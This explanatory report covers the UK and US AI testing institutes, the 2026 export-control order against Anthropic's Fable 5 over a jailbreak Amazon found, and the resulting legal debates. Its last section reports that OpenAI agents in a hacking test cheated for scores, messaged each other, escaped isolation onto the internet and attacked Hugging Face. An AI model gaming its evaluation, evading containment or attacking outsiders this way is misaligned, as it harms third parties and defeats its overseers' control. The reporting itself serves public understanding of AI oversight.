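Britain and the United States set up offices to test frontier AI models before any AI disaster forced them to. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one on November 1, 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the British one the next day, at the first international AI safety summit. Each was called the AI Safety Institute and was meant to find out what the most capable models could do, if possible before their release. Neither has had the power to order a company to hand over a model. They have since diverged in funding, staffing and how much they tell the public.

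### Origins and changes of name

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small unit that bought Covid vaccines. The vaccine unit's head, Kate Bingham, came from venture capital, reported directly to the prime minister and hired people who knew the drug industry. Her team ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and in December 2020 Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial.

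The AI taskforce copied this arrangement. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June 2023, reported to the prime minister and recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. When Sunak turned the taskforce into an institute that November, it already had a team of experts and a budget. Britain had assembled both within about six months, but it had not changed the law.

The American institute started inside NIST with much less money than the British one. Its funding for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

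Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A bill in Congress would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

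### Access by agreement

UK AISI relies on developers to voluntarily let it test their models. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later, the institute still had no powers of its own. In a June 2026 debate covered in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access".

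An institute that depends on companies' respect has a strong reason to do good work, because companies benefit from learning about flaws before their customers do. But a developer that disliked a finding could give UK AISI less time with its next model, or provide only an older version of that model, and the institute could do little except complain.

CAISI works under similar agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from the Biden administration. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or whether developers changed anything as a result.

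Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. A normal model may refuse to answer a question about a toxin, and the tester then cannot tell whether it could have answered. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure what information the model could give to a user who gets around them or a thief who steals the weights. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint taskforce.

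The institutes have a memorandum that lets them share research and testing. UK AISI seems to have been better than CAISI at finding problems, even in American models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points to the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because CAISI may have told the companies about flaws that they did not publish, and some of its work is secret.

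### What UK AISI can measure

The best example of the British institute's work is its 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. UK AISI built a simulated computer network and tested whether the model could carry out a 32-step attack on it from start to finish without human help. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and in six of ten in later tests.

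A long chain of steps is a much harder test than a set of separate questions, because one failure can end the run. Suppose a run has 32 equally difficult steps, and success on one does not affect the next. A model that finishes 30 percent of its runs would succeed at about 96.3 percent of individual steps, since 0.963^32 is roughly 0.3. To finish 60 percent of runs, it would need to succeed at about 98.4 percent of steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from an error. But they show how a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails at a long attack into one that usually succeeds.

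Ten runs is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The rise from three to six could also be luck. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 18 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The first result is more informative than the rise, because a single complete run is enough to prove that the model can do it. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so the test does not show how the model would do against a well-defended company.

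Even with these limits, the test gave officials a figure that did not come from Anthropic. A developer has reason to exaggerate its model's abilities to impress investors, and reason to play them down to avoid alarming regulators.

UK AISI also found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that restricts access to a dangerous closed model can use this estimate to judge how long the restriction will help. On the latest figures, defenders would have about half a year to fix their systems before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

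### Budgets and staff

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets disagree. Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press, in a November 2026 story for ABC News, says CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. The two outlets count CAISI's money differently, so both figures are roughly right.

In the 2025 spending review, the British government pledged £240 million for UK AISI over several years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That comes to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts the annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

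Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems, and is spending the money over two years. That gives it about $15 million this year. Transformer's ratio includes the loan, while the Associated Press counts only the appropriation. The AP's figure of one-eighth fits a British budget of about £60 million.

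| CAISI's annual funding | Amount | UK AISI's £66 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation alone | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Appropriation and half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Level in the House bill | $20 million | 4.4 |
| Level its sponsor wants | $100 million | 0.9 |

The British figure will soon be out of date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, includes plans for an additional £120 million for UK AISI but does not state how many years the money covers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue.

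Budgets somewhat exaggerate the difference in testing capacity, because UK AISI spends some of its budget on research grants to outsiders, while CAISI can borrow experts from other American agencies, whose budgets are not counted in its own. Staff numbers are a useful check, and Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. UK AISI has said it has over 100 technical staff, so the ratio suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people. Transformer still calls them some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models and is now CAISI's head of AI safety. A small team can examine a few models well, but the government now also wants CAISI to set standards, study foreign models and advise other agencies.

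### CAISI loses its director

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his existing job.

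Putting someone straight from a frontier developer in charge of testing its models and its rivals' raises reasonable concerns about conflicts of interest. An administration could address them by keeping a new director out of decisions about a former employer. If the administration instead removed Burns over a quarrel with the company, other experts would learn that their careers in government depend on the White House's view of their last employer. CAISI already competes for staff with companies that pay far more.

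In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They wanted it removed while they finished an executive order on the same subject.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order, which Trump signed on June 2, gave the NSA the main role in judging the hacking abilities of commercial AI models. Its text is in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) gives the order's number as 14409.

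The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA were to lead the creation of a classified set of tests for these abilities within 60 days. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the company can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company could then use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The public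 may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model.

In a separate clause, Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers other laws give them. Later that month the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

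Lawyers who advise technology companies doubt that the framework will stay fully voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that schemes most companies join tend to become a standard that everyone must meet. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out could lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. The NSA could therefore gain a good deal of influence over releases without any new legal authority.

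The argument for giving the NSA this job is strong. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about what foreign hackers can already do. Unlike the Computer Security Act of 1987, Trump's order gives the decision to the agency that has the experts.

The arrangement also has drawbacks, most obviously secrecy. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws could help it do so. This gives the agency a reason to keep secret some flaws that a purely defensive agency would want to fix.

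The classified tests also cover only hacking, which leaves biological and chemical risks to CAISI and others. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm. Scale built it with CAISI, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale and CAISI had announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before this first result. New models appear every few months, so by the time a test that takes this long to build is ready, models may be much more capable than those it was designed for.

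### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models for the government. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

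The order's 60 days ran out at the beginning of August. That month members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, and in November the Associated Press reported that publication had not resumed.

Officials can have good reasons to withhold findings that could help attackers, such as a detailed account of how a model gets past a defence. But CAISI could leave out such details and still publish a model's scores, how they compare with earlier models and whether its safeguards held. UK AISI did much the same when it reported how often Mythos Preview completed its simulated attack. Without any public reports, Congress, foreign governments and most of the companies that have to defend themselves must rely on what developers say about their own models.

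Secrecy also removes a check like the one Congress created in 1957, when it opened the reports of the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers to the public. If officials overrule CAISI's scientists in private, nobody outside government can ask the officials why.

### The bill to give CAISI a legal basis

No law specifically establishes CAISI, so a future administration could abolish it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, on June 25, 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

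The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. According to Transformer, House procedure also prevented a bill from authorising more for CAISI than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

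Almost everyone who spoke publicly about CAISI's budget in 2026 wanted to increase it. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both supported more money. In July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI also asked for more resources for CAISI. This suggests that developers find CAISI's testing useful, but OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because a familiar civilian office may be less likely than security officials to call a model dangerous and delay its release.

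Despite broad agreement, Congress has not passed a law. By September 17, none of the bills that the Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine his larger AI package into one bill that could get a vote in December. H.R. 9363 and the DNA screening bills will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass them. CAISI's appropriation has not changed in the three years since its founding.

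Some members of Congress want a stronger law, with the NSA in charge. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine them, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The deadline protects developers from long government delays, but it means an agency with too few testers would let models through unexamined.

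### Independence and closeness to power

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that politicians will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

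Burns's removal and the halt to publication suggest that political officials want control over the centre, though nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISI finding. Such control is worse when it's informal, because Congress can't easily question an official about unwritten instructions.

UK AISI is also well connected within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and passes its findings to regulators. Computer Weekly reports that a government minister told the House of Lords the institute will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to Transformer, these connections help to explain why the institute has more influence than CAISI.

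Closeness alone is therefore a poor explanation for CAISI's problems. The British government announced its institute's move in Parliament, gave it more money and let it keep publishing, so others can notice if ministers ignore its findings. But this openness rests on custom, and a prime minister could probably silence the institute. The government also has growing ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new state laboratory on AI and biosecurity with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but ministers who depend on such gifts may be less eager to publicise a donor's failures.

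Members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of NIST. H.R. 9363 would require a study of making it a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some members of the Science Committee have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists mainly to promote business. But those departments have their own interests, and Energy and War buy AI. Giving the director a fixed term and CAISI a legal duty to publish would protect it more directly than moving it.

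Complete distance from politics would not help much either, because CAISI's experts need some way to reach the people who decide. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has four leaders, and none comes from the Commerce Department, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In June 2026, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced it offline, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

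## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026. It was a version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted organisations because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to keep those abilities from the general public. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use either model without a licence, and the company shut off both for everyone. This was the first time the US government had forced a frontier model out of public use, and it used export law, which Congress wrote to keep goods and know-how away from foreign rivals.

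### A warning from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they told him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name the companies.

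The two sides give conflicting accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said on the record that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix the flaw nor pull the model, and that officials then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that Amodei asked for more time and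 information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, an answer both sides could be describing.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy that Bloomberg saw and Business Standard quoted. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the requirement also covered the company's foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

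Under the order's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model taken away from everyone and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve this. No document shows that intention, but it would fit the demand earlier that day to take both models down, if Anthropic's source described the call correctly.

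The letter and the shutdown are well documented. Anthropic published a statement that evening, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Accounts of the phone calls and the motives come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, and Amazon won't discuss its conversations with governments.

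The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Concern about who had access to Mythos would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Another report, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

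### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time allowing a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline because the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its return, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

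On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), said that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 went back only to a set of American organisations.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier in the meantime, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for official tests.

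Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No American law requires a developer to get approval for a new model, and Trump's June 2 executive order had ruled out using its testing framework to create such a requirement.

### The legal grounds

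Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a regulation normally requires. Commerce has sent them to Nvidia about chips for China. They usually concern particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

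The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One, Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. To identify these technologies, the section requires several agencies to consider whether other countries are developing them, how controls would affect American research, and whether the controls would work. The public must also have a chance to comment. In the newsletter *What Hath Anthropic Wrought?*, binarybreakaway, who has taken part in such interagency reviews, argues that the order skipped these steps. The government could reply that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait, but it has not said publicly that it ever put models like Fable 5 through the process.

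The second ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, one of the customers cut off, has employees in Canada and sued to overturn the order.

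### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of it.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a computer that Anthropic controls and get answers back. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards away from the model.

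Some of the model's answers might also count as exports. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for certain cyberattacks. But most answers contain no such information, so this theory supports a total ban only if the safeguards cannot stop the dangerous ones.

The order's most far-reaching step was to treat any use of the model as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's computer is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A legislature may also pass a bill just to remove doubt, so the bill's passage is good evidence of a gap but not proof.

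Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's legal grounds were public, found the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. A challenger must therefore show that Commerce exceeded its powers, as Legion argued, or that it violated the Constitution. A free-speech claim would face questions that the encryption cases left open. Once Commerce lifted the controls, a court had little left to block, so the case may never settle whether the order was lawful.

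### Who judged the danger

The government did consult experts. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could get around the safeguards. The AI Daily Brief says that Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross treated this review as "proof" in their calls with Amodei.

But showing that a jailbreak works does not show how much it helps an attacker. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't provide.

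Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders ask every day. Dozens of other security practitioners called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The NSA may have known something they did not, but it has not published its review.

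Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the two sides could agree about the test and still disagree about the order. A government can restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability, or only if it adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools. A working jailbreak might be enough under the first standard, but Anthropic's defence relied on the second. Hoefer sees a serious case for the first, since no one can take an ability back once it has spread. He also points out that it is much easier to administer, because officials judging added risk must know what all the other leading models can currently do, and agencies without enough experts will tend to restrict more than they need to.

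CAISI was the civilian office best placed to make that comparison. The United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The AI Daily Brief's account of the June 12 calls names Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but nobody from CAISI.

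CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. Only Anthropic has reported the researchers' view, and CAISI could not confirm or correct that account because officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments. Even a published assessment might not have changed the decision, since, as Hoefer notes, there is no public standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

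### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government what the model could do. At officials' request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

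Commerce did not send OpenAI a letter, and the voluntary testing framework in Trump's June 2 order was not finished. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and an administration official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, questions how voluntary the government's reviews are after the order against Anthropic, which had also cooperated before release.

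A staged release is much better for customers than a recall. Fable 5's users had automated work stopped halfway through, while GPT-5.6's staged release caused no such interruption. But a company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to appeal. The public also can't tell whether officials asked for a delay because of a test result or just because they were nervous.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

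Suspicions about the June order were stronger because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed early in 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is normally for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and no administration had publicly applied it to an American company. The designation barred the armed forces from using Claude, and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

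Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the designation in the other case. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in late August. She said that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, denied the company proper notice and ignored its own procedures. She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared sabotage.

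Lin did not rule on the export order, and the evidence that officials meant it as punishment is mixed. Hegseth celebrated it publicly. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, although an official told Axios that none of them reached Mythos's level. But a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic raised the alarm, Sacks said that the problem should be easy to resolve, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks of imposing them. Fear of the model seems a more likely motive than revenge, though distrust of the company probably made officials less patient.

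An official who did want to punish a company could use the same letter, which need not give reasons and takes effect before a court can review it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to using export controls selectively against a company the administration dislikes. If other developers believe their next release depends on the White House's goodwill, they also have a reason to stay quiet about government policy and to accept military contracts they would otherwise have refused.

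### Biden's reporting rule under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration had also applied an old law to frontier developers, but it asked for much less. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct industry towards defence needs. One section lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey military suppliers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the department to use this power to collect regular reports from AI developers.

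Biden's order required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

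Critics said Congress had never meant a law about wartime production to regulate civilian software. Mayer Brown and others raised a similar objection to the order against Anthropic. But Biden's requirement was public, applied to every company above the same threshold, and could not stop a release. Commerce also asked for comments on its proposed regulation. These features made the requirement hard to use against one company, and after 15 months the government still had no final rule.

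The reports would probably not have prevented the June 2026 crisis. Anthropic had told officials about the release several times, according to a source close to the company, and had let the government test the model. But the government had no agreed way to decide what to do with the information.

### The case for acting quickly

The strongest defence of the order is that officials had about a day to judge a threat that might have caused irreversible harm. Anthropic itself had said Mythos's hacking abilities were too dangerous for the general public. If Amazon had found a way to reach them through Fable 5, criminals might soon find it too. The government could restore access later, as it did, but it could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. An ordinary regulation would have taken years. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the cybersecurity concern may have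 been legitimate but leaves open whether the response was misguided.

This defence is too broad, because it would justify recalling almost any frontier model. Anthropic argues that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, also doubts that any technical fix will last. But in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* he warns that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, as happened with encryption. When Fable 5 became unavailable, some companies switched to cheaper Chinese models.

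A less drastic order might have dealt with the danger. Commerce could have given Anthropic several days to block the technique while watching for attempts to use it, or required the company to limit Fable 5's programming features until then. Whether that would have been safe depends on what the NSA found.

### What a clearer statute would fix

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but it had already accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

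Congress could easily settle whether using a model counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle it, but on its own the act would make the next order easier to defend in court without making it fairer. Congress would also need to require written reasons for an order, with a secret annex if necessary, and set a short deadline after which an emergency order lapses unless a court or a senior panel confirms it. A company would then know what it had to fix, and officials could still act within a day.

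Disproportionate orders are harder to prevent by law. Congress could require officials to compare a model with others on the market and to try milder measures first. But section 4817 already requires the government to consider what other countries are developing, and that did not prevent the order. Such conditions have little effect unless judges can enforce them, and Congress would have to give courts more power to review export decisions for that to happen.

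Someone also has to make the technical comparison. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The jailbreak Amazon reported would presumably score low on the first measure. A law could adopt a similar scale, but an agency without its own testers would have to accept a score from either the developer or whoever reported the flaw. In this case, the reporter, Amazon, was also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

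Any law that leaves room for judgement would still allow favouritism. It would be harder to single out one company if the threshold covered every developer and technical staff whom the White House couldn't easily dismiss made the decision. Hegseth ignored the procedures already in the law on supply-chain risks. Lin could rule against him partly because those procedures existed, but her final decision came about six months after the designation.

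## The 2026 incidents with AI agents and the official response

In July, ten days after Fable 5 came back online, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. No federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to do anything, although the Commerce Department had forced a model offline in June because of attacks that might happen. Another OpenAI agent had already got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not find out until August.

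### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. The models ran as agents without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and the company meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scoring.

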